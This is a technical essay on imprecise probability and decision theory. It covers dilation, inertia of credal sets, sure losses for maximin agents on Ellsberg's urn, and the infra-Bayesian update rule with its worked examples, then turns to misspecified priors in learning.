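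This effect is called dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, define it as the case where every possible result of an experiment widens an event's range of probabilities at both ends. It also happens with Walley's coin, which is tossed twice with an unknown link between the tosses. Seeing the second toss widens the probability of heads on the first from 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. The coin ticket that cost the maximin agent its fee was also a bet on a match, in that case between a coin and the weather.

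Some critics think dilation refutes imprecise probabilities. They argue that new information should reduce ignorance, or leave it unchanged if irrelevant, and that a fair coin is irrelevant. Pedersen and Wheeler reply that dilation can happen only if the agent's evidence leaves open a dependence between the experiment and the event. They draw on theorems that Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman proved in 1993. When an experiment dilates an event, the credal set must contain some distributions under which a given result makes the event more likely, some under which it makes the event less likely, and some under which the two are independent. In the example, heads raises the probability of M if *p* is above 1/2 and lowers it if *p* is below 1/2. The agent knows that the coin is independent of the company's profits, but not that it is independent of the match. Pedersen and Wheeler think that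 the best-known puzzles about dilation, including those of the philosophers Roger White, Scott Sturgeon and James Joyce, rest on an equivocation about which events are independent.

This reply seems right for the matching coin. The exact 1/2 came from a hedge between two opposite bets on E, not from any knowledge of the company, and the toss removes the hedge. If the agent kept M at 1/2 after seeing heads, it would have to give the company's profits a probability of 1/2 as well, and so would have obtained an exact probability for something it knew nothing about by tossing an unrelated coin.

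Other theorists accept credal sets but would change how agents revise them. Henry Kyburg's theory always uses the most precise estimate available, which prevents dilation of this kind but conflicts with conditionalization. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, explore both changing the update rule and restricting which credal sets count as reasonable. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman show in *Divisive conditioning* (1997) that in some statistical models dilation occurs even as the amount of data grows without limit.

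### Paying to stay ignorant

Even if dilated beliefs are reasonable, they can make an agent act oddly. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a precise agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses. An agent that looks can pick the best action for each possible finding, and the average value of those choices is at least as high as that of any single action picked in advance. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with this result.

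In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) describe an agent offered a bet on a marble drawn from one of two urns. Each urn holds ten marbles, and a fair coin determines which urn is used. The bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Suppose first that the agent knows that one urn holds only black marbles and the other only white, and knows which is which. If it has to decide before learning which urn the coin selected, the bet has an expected value of 1. If it learns the urn first, it bets only when the coin has selected the black urn, which gives an expected value of 1.5 over the coin toss.

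Suppose instead that the agent knows only that the two urns hold ten black and ten white marbles in total, but not how they are divided. Black still has a probability of exactly 1/2, so the bet is still worth 1. But once the agent hears which urn it is, the probability of black dilates to the range from 0 to 1, and the expected value of the bet ranges from −1 to 3. A maximin agent will then turn the bet down and get 0, whichever urn it hears about. If it foresees this, it will pay any fee below 1 to avoid hearing which urn it is.

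As with the coin ticket, the agent pays to prevent a choice that it foresees making, which a resolute agent would have no reason to do. If the fee is 0.5, the agent ends up 0.5 poorer in every state than if it had heard the information and taken the bet. Bradley and Steele compare the credal set to a committee. One member is sure that the black marbles are all in the first urn, and another is sure that they are all in the second. Each would welcome the information if she could make the later choice alone. But both know that the committee, which uses maximin, will refuse the bet if it hears the information, so they agree to pay not to hear it.

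Maximality is less troubling here. After hearing about the urn, the agent may either bet or not, so it cannot predict what it will do, and it is permitted but not required to pay to avoid the news. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence. They add that earlier work shows no other decision rule for credal sets can do better, and they conclude that an acceptable rule may permit such payments but should not demand them. This is a modest defence, since the agent may still waste its money. But it suggests that the combination of maximin and dilation, rather than the credal set itself, compels an agent to refuse free information.

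### Credal sets that never learn

Dilation widens a narrow range. Another problem, called inertia, is that the usual rule may never narrow a range that starts out as wide as possible. Suppose an agent is watching tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown, and its credal set contains every prior distribution over the possible biases. One of these priors is certain that the coin lands heads 1 time in 100. A run of a thousand heads is extremely unlikely under this prior but not impossible, so conditioning does not remove the prior from the set. Conditioning also leaves the prior unchanged, because all its weight is on one bias. Priors certain of even lower biases survive in the same way, so after a thousand heads the agent's probability for another head still runs from 0 to 1.

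Banning dogmatic priors does not solve the problem. For any amount of data, the set would still contain a prior that gives some weight to every bias but so much to a bias of 1 in 100 that the data cannot overcome it. The generalized Bayes rule does not help, because the run of heads had a lower probability of zero. Miranda notes that many updated prices are then coherent, and that the most cautious ones value every gamble at its worst payoff consistent with what the agent has learned.

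Walley's partial remedy was to leave out the stubborn priors but keep the agent's initial opinion about the next observation as vague as possible. In his imprecise Dirichlet model, each prior behaves like a record of *s* imaginary earlier observations. The number *s* is the same for every prior, but the proportions of each outcome in the imaginary record can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. For a coin that has landed heads *h* times in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss runs from

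*h* / (*n* + *s*) to (*h* + *s*) / (*n* + *s*).

With *s* set to 2, the agent's probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1 before any tosses. After 7 heads in 10 tosses it ranges from 0.58 to 0.75, and after 700 in 1,000 it ranges from roughly 0.699 to 0.701. The agent learns because there is a fixed limit on how much evidence any prior in the set can outweigh.

The agent in this model starts in a state of only near-ignorance, because it has opinions about combinations of tosses even though it has none about the next toss. With *s* at 2, before seeing any tosses, it will pay up to 2/3 for a bet that pays 1 if the first two come up the same. A larger *s* makes the agent learn more slowly, and an agent that knows nothing has little basis for choosing the value.

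Inertia also returns if the observations are slightly unreliable. Some priors in the model put nearly all their weight on biases close to zero. A single head observed with certainty is enough to overturn such a prior, because a coin that never lands heads could not have produced it. But if the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misreading a toss, the head could be an error, and under a prior concentrated closely enough near zero, even a thousand heads in a row are probably all errors. The range of probabilities for heads on the next toss then stays at 0 to 1. Few real measurements are free of error, so this seriously limits the remedy.

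### Whether repeated updates settle

More generally, learning requires repeated updates to settle. Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, ask when an update rule has a fixed point, a credal set that the rule leaves unchanged. They prove that at least one exists if the space of outcomes is compact (a bounded, closed range of numbers is an example) and the rule is continuous, so that a small change in the credal set before the update makes only a small change afterwards. Without continuity, a fixed point may not exist. Suppose a rule shifts an agent's probability range for an event up by 0.1 if its top end is below 0.9, and otherwise down by 0.1. This rule has no fixed point because the top end always moves.

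To show where repeated updating leads, the paper relies on a stronger condition than the one needed for a fixed point to exist. The rule must be a contraction, which means that applying it to any two different credal sets brings them closer together by at least some amount that depends on how far apart they were. There is then only one fixed point, and repeated updating leads to it from any starting set. Conditioning on evidence that no hypothesis rules out does not satisfy this condition if dogmatic priors are allowed, because each of them is a fixed point. The set containing every prior is also a fixed point, so a credal set can be stable because the agent has learned nothing.

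Caprio and colleagues exclude dogmatic priors by requiring densities bounded away from zero and infinity. They claim that Bayesian updating on the same evidence at every step is then a contraction, provided the probability that each hypothesis gives the evidence is bounded in the same way. An example with two hypotheses that give the evidence probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 counts against this claim. Priors of 0.90 and 0.95 for the first hypothesis become 0.50 and 0.68, so they move apart. The ratio of their odds does not shrink either, because Bayes' rule multiplies both odds by the same factor. With repeated updating, both priors do approach certainty in the second hypothesis, but that limit is itself dogmatic, so the restriction excludes it.

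The paper's simulation is consistent with this. It starts with only three normal priors, none of them dogmatic, centred on 2, 3 and −2 for a quantity whose true value is 0. The changes from one round of updating to the next quickly shrink towards zero. Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that an agent seldom sees the same evidence at every step. When the evidence varies, they can place the limit between two other credal sets under further conditions, but whether a limit exists depends on the case. The existence theorem still holds, but it gives little reason to expect that an agent with a very wide credal set will learn.

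### A sure loss on the three-colour urn

A maximin agent can also lose money by updating on ordinary information. Ellsberg's 1961 paper included a second urn problem, in which one urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet is on one or two colours and pays 1 if the ball drawn is one of them. Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow".

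Maximin produces both preferences. Red has a probability of exactly 1/3, while black's could be 0. "Black or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3, while the probability of "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3, if there are no yellow balls. Together, the preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets is the first pair with the same payment for yellow added to each bet.

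Suppose a maximin agent holds the bet on "red or yellow" and conditions every distribution when it learns something. An opponent offers to replace this bet with one on "black or yellow" for a fee of 0.1. The agent accepts because the swap raises its lowest expected value from 1/3 to 2/3 before the fee. Someone then draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow.

If the ball is yellow, the agent collects 1, as it would have with its original bet, but it has paid the 0.1 fee. If the ball is not yellow, the agent's current bet pays only if the ball is black. Its probability for black now ranges from 0, if all 60 uncertain balls are yellow, to 2/3, if they are all black. Its probability for red ranges from 1/3 to 1. The opponent offers to exchange the bet on black for a bet on red for another 0.1, and the agent accepts because the exchange raises its lowest expected value from 0 to 1/3,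 less the fee.

The agent now has the payoffs of its original bet minus the fees, so it has lost 0.1 if the ball is yellow and 0.2 if it is not. This is a sure loss, even though the agent strictly preferred each trade when it made it. Looking ahead or committing to its first plan would have prevented this loss, but both approaches have problems for a maximin agent.

The agent lacks dynamic consistency. A dynamically consistent agent still prefers the action its earlier plan prescribed after it learns something new. This agent planned to hold "black or yellow" to the end, but abandoned that plan when it heard that the ball was not yellow. It switched because maximin used different distributions at different times, and no single urn justifies both trades. Before the news, the worst case for "red or yellow" was an urn with no yellow balls. After the news, the worst case for black was an urn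 in which all 60 non-red balls were yellow.

Walley's agent can avoid this loss. Swapping "red or yellow" for "black or yellow" gains 1 if the ball is black and loses 1 if it is red, so the swap's expected value ranges from −1/3 to 1/3. The agent's prices therefore do not commit it to the trade, even without a fee, and the same is true of the later swap from black to red. Maximality permits both trades at a fee of 0.1 but requires neither.

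### Rectangular credal sets

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a condition, rectangularity, that makes maximin dynamically consistent. A credal set is rectangular with respect to some news the agent expects if it contains every distribution formed by taking the probabilities of the possible pieces of news from one member of the set, and the conditional probabilities after each piece from any member, possibly a different one for each piece.

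When this holds, the agent can work out the lowest expected value of a bet in two steps and get the same answer as in one:

L(*f*) = L(L(*f* | news)).

The inner term is the value the agent will give the bet once it has heard the news. The outer term is the lowest expected value of that later value, calculated before the agent hears the news. Since the agent's current value for each plan already accounts for its later values, it has no reason to abandon the best plan when the news arrives.

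The credal set for Ellsberg's urn fails this test. "Black or yellow" is worth 2/3 when evaluated in one step. In two steps, it is worth 1 if the ball is yellow and 0 if it isn't, so its lowest expected value is 0, because there may be no yellow balls. To make the set rectangular, the agent has to combine every probability of yellow between 0 and 2/3 with every probability of red given "not yellow" between 1/3 and 1. This changes the lowest expected values as follows.

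| Bet | Original credal set | Rectangular credal set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

The agent now prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". It refuses the first swap, and if it learns that the ball is not yellow, it keeps its bet on red. It therefore avoids the sure loss, but it no longer has one of the two preferences that maximin was supposed to explain.

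The enlarged set is hard to accept as a description of what the agent believes. The lowest value for red comes from a distribution that fits an urn with 10 red balls, 20 black and 60 yellow, and the value of 0 for "black or yellow" comes from one that fits an urn with 90 red balls. The agent knows that exactly 30 balls are red, so it knows both urns are impossible. If the enlarged set is only a device for making choices, it no longer represents the agent's evidence, which was the main reason for having a credal set.

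Rectangularity also depends on which announcement the agent expects. If someone is going to announce whether the ball is red, instead of whether it is yellow, the original credal set is already rectangular. Every distribution in it gives red a probability of 1/3, and the set allows every division of the rest between black and yellow. The agent can then keep both of Ellsberg's preferences without being inconsistent. So two agents with the same information about the urn would need different credal sets if they expected different announcements, and an agent that did not know which announcement was coming could not tell which set to use.

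After hearing that the ball is not yellow, the agent treats "black or yellow" as a bet on black alone and ignores the payment it would have received for yellow, which made the bet safe. The agent could instead keep its original credal set and change what it retains when it learns something. Infra-Bayesianism's update rule records that payment.

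## The infra-Bayesian update rule

When an observation rules out some possible futures, an infra-Bayesian agent stores the reward it expected in them and includes it in every later comparison.

Vanessa Kosoy and Appel, who writes as Diffractor, published the theory in 2020. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* credits Kosoy with almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel with writing them up and filling in the proofs. They later added a note recommending that newcomers read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) instead, because their own posts use obsolete notation and are hard to learn from. Gelb works mostly with credal sets and covers the more general objects only in the last part.

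Kosoy wanted a theory of how agents learn from rewards (reinforcement learning) in environments too complex to be among their hypotheses. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, she said she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she began. She and Appel started with credal sets and maximin, and found that conditioning every distribution made the agent abandon its own plans. The best maximin plan often hedges between branches, but after conditioning, the agent ignores the branches that didn't occur and has no reason to carry out the hedge. Kosoy and Appel's solution is equivalent to a rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1993, which they stated in terms of how an agent ranks its actions. Kosoy regards the connection with reinforcement learning as the main novelty.

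### Measures with a constant attached

The theory replaces each probability distribution in a credal set with an a-measure, short for affine measure. This is a pair (λμ, *b*), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor of at least zero, and *b* is a constant of at least zero. Its value for a gamble *f* is

λ E_μ[*f*] + *b*.

At the start, λ is 1 and *b* is 0, so the a-measure is an ordinary distribution. As the agent learns, λ tracks the probability under μ of the observations so far, and *b* tracks the expected reward under μ on the branches those observations ruled out.

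An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and the agent values a gamble at the lowest value that any member gives it:

V(*f*) = inf over (λμ, *b*) in the set of λ E_μ[*f*] + *b*.

Rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The set must be nonempty, closed and convex, and V must be uniformly continuous. A reward of 0 in every state must have value 0, and a reward of 1 in every state must have value 1. These last two conditions serve the same purpose as requiring probabilities to add up to 1.

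Different sets of a-measures can give every gamble the same value. To make each belief correspond to one set, Kosoy and Appel add every element that leaves all the values unchanged. Some of these additions are sa-measures, which have negative weight in places and a constant large enough to make up for it. The agent can ignore them when it computes a value, since the a-measures are enough to find the minimum. Kosoy and Appel compare them to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but not in results.

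### Restrict, add, renormalize

Suppose the agent observes an event B, and let *g* be the reward that its plan would have earned in each state outside B. The first two steps change every a-measure in the set as follows:

(λμ, *b*) becomes (λμ restricted to B, *b* + λ E_μ[*g* · 1_notB]),

where 1_notB is 1 if B fails to happen and 0 if it happens. The agent deletes the weight that μ gave to states outside B and adds the reward it expected there to the constant. The third step restores the normalization. If the new set gives value *v*₀ to a reward of 0 everywhere in B, and value *v*₁ to a reward of 1 everywhere in B, the agent subtracts *v*₀ from every constant and then divides every measure and constant by *v*₁ − *v*₀.

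Dynamic consistency follows almost at once. Take two plans that do the same thing outside B, where they earn *g*, and suppose the first earns *f* inside B. Before the observation, an a-measure values the first plan at

λ E_μ[*f* · 1_B] + λ E_μ[*g* · 1_notB] + *b*.

After the first two steps, the updated a-measure gives *f* this value, since the middle term has moved into the constant, and the same holds for the second plan. The lowest values are therefore unchanged. Subtracting the same number from both and dividing both by the same positive number doesn't change which is higher, so whichever plan looked better before the observation still looks better after it.

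With a single distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. The subtraction removes the only constant, and the division turns μ restricted to B into μ conditioned on B. A precise agent can therefore safely forget the branches it has ruled out. When the set contains several distributions, their constants usually differ, and the differences help determine which distribution is the worst case.

The rule fails if *v*₁ equals *v*₀, which means that nothing the agent could earn inside B would change its guarantee. This resembles conditioning on an event of probability zero. An agent that puts ordinary prior probabilities on several infradistributions is less exposed to this problem. When it learns B, it multiplies the weight of each infradistribution by that infradistribution's own *v*₁ − *v*₀, so any for which the difference is zero drop out. If each infradistribution is a single probability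 distribution, *v*₁ − *v*₀ is the probability it gives to B, and the calculation is again Bayes' rule.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements the rule for decisions with finitely many outcomes. The agent needs only a finite list of a-measures, the corners of the set, because the lowest value always occurs at a corner. The first two steps are linear and create no new corners, so the list does not grow as the agent learns.

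### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

Diffractor and Vanessa motivate the constant with two environments. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, the agent gets 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in. It has four deterministic plans.

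| Says after heads | Says after tails | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Always saying "tails" is the best policy, with a guaranteed expected reward of 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.25. Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave heads a probability of 1/2, so conditioning leaves the agent as uncertain between them as before. Saying "heads" now gives a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gives 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The lowest expected reward is 0 for either answer, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan of saying "tails".

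A small change turns the tie into a reversal. If REVERSE HEADS paid 0.1 instead of 0 for saying "heads" after heads, matching the coin would guarantee 0.3, still less than 0.5. But after seeing heads, the agent would strictly prefer to say "heads", because its lowest reward for doing so would be 0.1, compared with 0 otherwise.

The infra-Bayesian agent handles the original problem differently. Its plan was to say "tails" after tails, which would have earned 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Tails had a probability of 1/2, so the agent stores half of each amount as a constant, 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. It also scales the heads branch by 0.5 in both environments. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The lowest value is 0.25 for "heads" and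 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the toss, so the agent says "tails". Renormalizing changes these lowest values to 0 and 0.5 but keeps their order.

The agent can do better than either action by randomizing. Suppose it says "tails" after tails, and after heads it says "heads" with probability *q*. Its expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5*q* in COPY and 0.75 − 0.5*q* in REVERSE HEADS. The two are equal when *q* is 1/4, which guarantees 0.625. The infra-Bayesian update gives the same answer after the coin has landed, because it compares the same two expressions. Conditioning the plain set instead makes the agent say "heads" with probability 1/2 after heads, which gives an initial guarantee of only 0.5.

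Diffractor and Vanessa nevertheless restrict their agents to deterministic plans, partly for a technical reason involving predictors and partly because randomizing assumes a source of random bits that the environment cannot read or tamper with. They model a randomizing device as part of the environment, so the agent can be uncertain about the device too. The answer of 0.5 is therefore right only for an agent with no randomizer that it trusts. If the device's probability of producing "heads" could be anything from 0.2 to 0.3, using it after heads would guarantee 0.6. If the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, the guarantee would fall to 0.25, and the agent would do better to say "tails" without using the device.

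### Evidence that favours one distribution

COPY and REVERSE HEADS assign the same probabilities to the coin, so the scale factors don't affect the choice. They matter when the distributions assign different probabilities to the evidence. Suppose a coin lands on one side nine times in ten, and the agent doesn't know which side. It sees one toss and can then either guess the next, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or decline and earn 0.5.

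The first toss lands heads. After the agent conditions every distribution on this result, its probability for heads still ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Guessing either side has a lowest expected reward of 0.1, so the agent declines to guess. It would also decline after tails, so it always earns 0.5. This is a small example of the inertia that keeps an agent with a wide credal set from learning.

A better plan is to guess that the second toss will repeat the first. This succeeds with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 whichever side the coin favours. An infra-Bayesian agent with this plan stores two a-measures when it sees heads, one for each side the coin might favour. If the coin favours heads, the scale is 0.9 and the constant is 0.01, the probability of tails followed by a correct guess of tails. If the coin favours tails, the scale is 0.1 and the constant is 0.81. Guessing heads is worth 0.82 in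 either case, while declining is worth 0.46 in the worst case. The agent guesses heads, so it has learned from the toss.

Storing the scale without the constant would be worse than storing neither. The lowest value would then be 0.01 for guessing heads, 0.05 for declining and 0.09 for guessing tails, so the agent would guess tails because it had seen heads. A distribution that made the observation unlikely has a small scale, which makes its values small. Without the constant to add the expected reward from other outcomes, that distribution looks like the worst case.

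### The urn and the coin ticket again

On Ellsberg's three-colour urn, the maximin agent paid to swap "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", learned that the ball was not yellow, and then paid again to swap black for red. The infra-Bayesian agent also accepts the first swap. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, it stores the payment of 1 that it would have received for yellow. The values for the two extreme urns are then as follows, excluding the first fee, which the agent has already paid whatever the ball's colour.

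| Urn | Stored constant | Keep the bet on black | Swap to red, before the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 red, 60 black | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 30 red, 60 yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Keeping the bet is worth 2/3 for every urn, while swapping can be worth as little as 1/3. The agent therefore refuses the second swap even if it is free, so the opponent cannot return it to its original bet after collecting two fees.

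Unlike the agent with a rectangular credal set, this agent keeps both of Ellsberg's preferences and its original credal set, and it can use the same set for a different announcement. The renormalizing factor in this example is 1, although the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1. The factor measures how much is at stake on the branch and is not in general a probability.

The rule also removes the maximin agent's reason to pay a fee on the coin ticket, which becomes a bet on rain if a fair coin lands heads and a bet on no rain if it lands tails. When the coin lands heads, the agent still counts the bet it would have held after tails. Keeping the ticket is worth 0.5, while taking the sure 0.4 is worth 0.325 in the worst case, so the agent keeps the ticket. More generally, an agent that updates this way and follows its best initial plan never has to pay to avoid free information,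 because it can plan to ignore what it hears.

### Which of Walley's guarantees survive

Credal sets are the special case of infradistributions in which every scale is 1 and every constant is 0, apart from the elements added for completeness. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes credal sets as generalizing probability distributions, and infradistributions as generalizing credal sets. On AXRP, Kosoy calls credal sets "crisp" infradistributions. An agent that starts with a credal set has coherent lower previsions in Walley's sense, but they may not stay coherent after an update.

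| Property of the agent's values | Credal set | Infradistribution in general |
|---|---|---|
| No gamble is worth less than its worst payoff | Yes | Yes |
| A gamble that pays at least as much in every state is worth at least as much | Yes | Yes |
| A mixture of two gambles is worth at least the average of their values | Yes | Yes |
| Halving a gamble's payoffs halves its value | Yes | No |
| Two gambles together are worth at least the sum of their separate values | Yes | No |
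| Adding a sure reward of *c* raises the value by *c* | Yes | No |

Scaling fails in the heads branch of COPY and REVERSE HEADS. After renormalizing, both scales are 1, and the constant is 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" yields 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, so its value is 0.5, the lower of 0 + 0.5 and 1 + 0. If it yielded only 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, both totals would be 0.5, so its value would still be 0.5. Two copies of this smaller gamble make up the original, so their combined value is 0.5, while their separate values sum to 1.

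Kosoy and Appel prove a counterpart of Walley's lower envelope theorem. Every infradistribution gives a value function V with the three surviving properties and the continuity and normalization already required, and every such function comes from exactly one infradistribution. Ordinary probability distributions are the case in which V is linear.

The earlier argument that an agent avoids one-shot Dutch books relies on the sum and scaling axioms, but another argument works without them. Suppose an agent prefers each of several bets, taken alone, to its present position. Pick an a-measure that gives the lowest value for that position. A bet can raise the agent's lowest value only if it raises the value given by this a-measure, so each bet must have a positive expected payoff under the a-measure's distribution μ. Since μ is the same for every bet, the bets together also have a positive expected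 payoff under μ and cannot lose in every state. This argument assumes only that the agent minimizes over a set of a-measures and that some member attains the minimum.

An agent offered bets in sequence avoids a sure loss if it starts with a credal set, knows which offers may come on each branch, and carries out the plan it judged best at the start. It could always plan to turn down every offer. A plan that left it poorer by some fixed amount in every state would have a lower worst-case expected payoff than that, so the agent would not choose it.

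Walley's partial-gain axiom can fail after an infra-Bayesian update, which should worry a designer. Suppose a credal set consists of two distributions and their mixtures. The first gives B a probability of 0.5 and expects no reward outside B. The second gives B a probability of 0 and expects a reward of 0.25. If B happens, a sure reward of 1 is worth 0.5 under the first distribution and 0.25 under the second, while a sure reward of 0.5 is worth 0.25 under both. The agent's guarantee is 0.25 either way, so it is indifferent between the two rewards and might choose the smaller one. The axiom rules this out, and an agent with a credal set always prefers the larger sure reward. The agent can avoid the problem by first discarding any option that another option beats in some state and at least matches in every other, as Troffaes does with interval dominance, but this step is an addition to the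 theory.

### Whether the rule is only a commitment

A precise Bayesian's posterior depends on its prior and the evidence, while an infra-Bayesian's also depends on its rewards and on what it would have done if the evidence had been different. Suppose the agent facing COPY and REVERSE HEADS had mistakenly planned to say "heads" after tails. Its stored constants would be 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. After seeing heads, it would value "heads" at 0.25 and "tails" at 0, so it would say "heads", even though it has the same credal set and evidence as the agent that says "tails".

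This makes the posterior a poor summary of what the agent knows. After yellow is ruled out, we can't use the updated set to tell how likely black is without knowing what the agent would have won on yellow. If the agent's goals change, its stored constants refer to rewards it no longer cares about, so it has to update again from the original credal set.

A further objection is that the rule merely redescribes a commitment, since a resolute maximin agent also keeps the coin ticket and refuses the second swap on the urn. The objection is right about behaviour, because the dynamic consistency argument works by showing that the updated values are the values of whole plans. On AXRP, Kosoy grants that an agent with a plain credal set could decide its entire policy in advance and follow it. But such an agent lacks a way to update.

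The update rule makes the infra-Bayesian agent's current preferences agree with its plan, whereas the resolute agent has to act against its current preferences to keep the ticket. The infra-Bayesian agent also doesn't need to remember every branch it has left behind, because one constant for each a-measure is enough. If *g* stays the same, updating on one event and then another gives the same result as updating once on both, so the agent can process its observations as they arrive.

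It saves less computation than memory, though. To compute the constants, the agent has to know what it would have done on the other branches and what that would have earned. If it gets this wrong, consistency will not correct the error. In the example of the coin that favours one side, if the agent had planned to decline after tails and then sees heads, guessing heads has a lowest value of 0.46 and declining is worth 0.5, so it declines. By the same reasoning, it would decline after tails if it had planned to decline after heads. Each choice supports the other, but the resulting plan earns 0.5, while another plan guarantees 0.82. The update preserves only the ranking of plans that differ solely on the observed branch, so the agent still has to find the best overall plan by some other means.

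Mistaken constants can even expose the agent to a sure loss that ordinary conditioning would have avoided. Suppose the probability of rain is between 0.25 and 0.75, and the agent holds a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't rain. An opponent swaps this for a bet on rain plus a bonus of 0.05, which raises the agent's guaranteed expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.30. A fair coin is then tossed and lands heads. The opponent offers to return the original bet in exchange for the bet on rain, the bonus and a further 0.05. The agent believes that after tails it would have kept the bet on rain and the bonus. Accepting would then give it opposite bets after heads and tails, with a guaranteed expected payoff of 0.5 across the two branches, so it accepts. But the opponent would have made the same offer after tails, and the agent would have accepted for the same reason. It therefore ends up with its original bet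 minus 0.05 in every state.

An agent that conditions every distribution would have refused the last swap, because the swap lowers the guarantee from 0.30 to 0.20. An infra-Bayesian agent would also have refused it if it had known about the offer it would have received after tails. The protection in sequences of bets therefore depends on knowing what would have happened on branches that the agent never sees, which is a lot to require of an agent in an unfamiliar environment.

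One can also ask why an agent should care about those branches at all, since once the coin has landed heads, it can't receive any reward from tails. In the version of REVERSE HEADS with a reward of 0.1, the agent turns down an action whose lowest reward is 0.1 and takes one that may yield nothing, to preserve a guarantee it had before the toss. Kosoy answers that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, since nothing forces an agent to respect its earlier prior there either. She adds that guarantees about learning are stated from the point of view of the prior, so an algorithm meant to achieve them should stay consistent with it.

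That is a good reason to build an agent this way if its designer cares about performance over all the situations it might meet, but a weaker reason for the agent to regard the result as its belief about the situation it is in. The comparison with Bayes' rule also holds only in part, because a precise agent can be consistent with its earlier plan without counting rewards it can no longer get. Kosoy has said she isn't sure the update rule was necessary for the theory's guarantees about learning, and that good learning algorithms seem to matter more in practice.

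## Learning when no hypothesis fully describes the world

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem on the merging of opinions, which guarantees that a precise Bayesian will learn if the true environment is among its hypotheses. According to *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the first post in Gelb's sequence, the theorem covers priors with a grain of truth, meaning that they give the true hypothesis positive probability, however small. An agent with such a prior will eventually predict its observations almost as well as if it had known the truth from the start.

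This is because the agent's probability for any series of observations is the average of the probabilities its hypotheses give that series, weighted by the prior. If the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/1000, the agent's probability is at least 1/1000 of the true hypothesis's probability for the same series. If the agent kept making clearly worse predictions than the true hypothesis, the ratio of its probability to the true hypothesis's would keep shrinking and eventually fall below 1/1000, which is impossible.

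The theorem covers only what the agent observes while it follows its policy. For example, an agent that always takes the same road to work may never correct a false belief about another road.

### Misspecified priors

A prior is misspecified if it gives the true hypothesis probability zero, as the prior of the agent that assumed independent tosses did when the coin alternated. If that agent initially considers every bias equally likely, it should predict with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *h* heads in *n* tosses. On the alternating coin, this probability converges to 1/2, and no fixed bias comes closer to the truth.

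Gelb describes another coin on which the rule never settles. It lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before.

| Run that has just ended | Heads so far | Tosses so far | Laplace's probability of heads | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 1 | 3 | 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 5 | 7 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
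| 8 tails | 5 | 15 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 21 | 31 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 21 | 63 | 0.34 | 64 heads |

The agent's confidence in a side peaks at the end of that side's run, just before a long run of the other side. After the 16 heads, it has seen 21 heads and 10 tails, so it favours heads for the next 11 tosses, all of which land tails. It favours the wrong side for about the first third of every run, and the runs keep getting longer. Simply guessing that each toss will repeat the last one would be wrong only once per run.

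### Why the truth is out of reach

A designer can't ensure a grain of truth by putting every possible environment into the prior, because no learner can do well in all of them. Computation sets another limit, which Gelb calls irreflexivity. To predict with a hypothesis, an agent has to compute what the hypothesis implies. The world contains the agent, so an exact computation of the world would include everything the agent computes and a great deal more. On AXRP, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents "have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", since all their hypotheses do.

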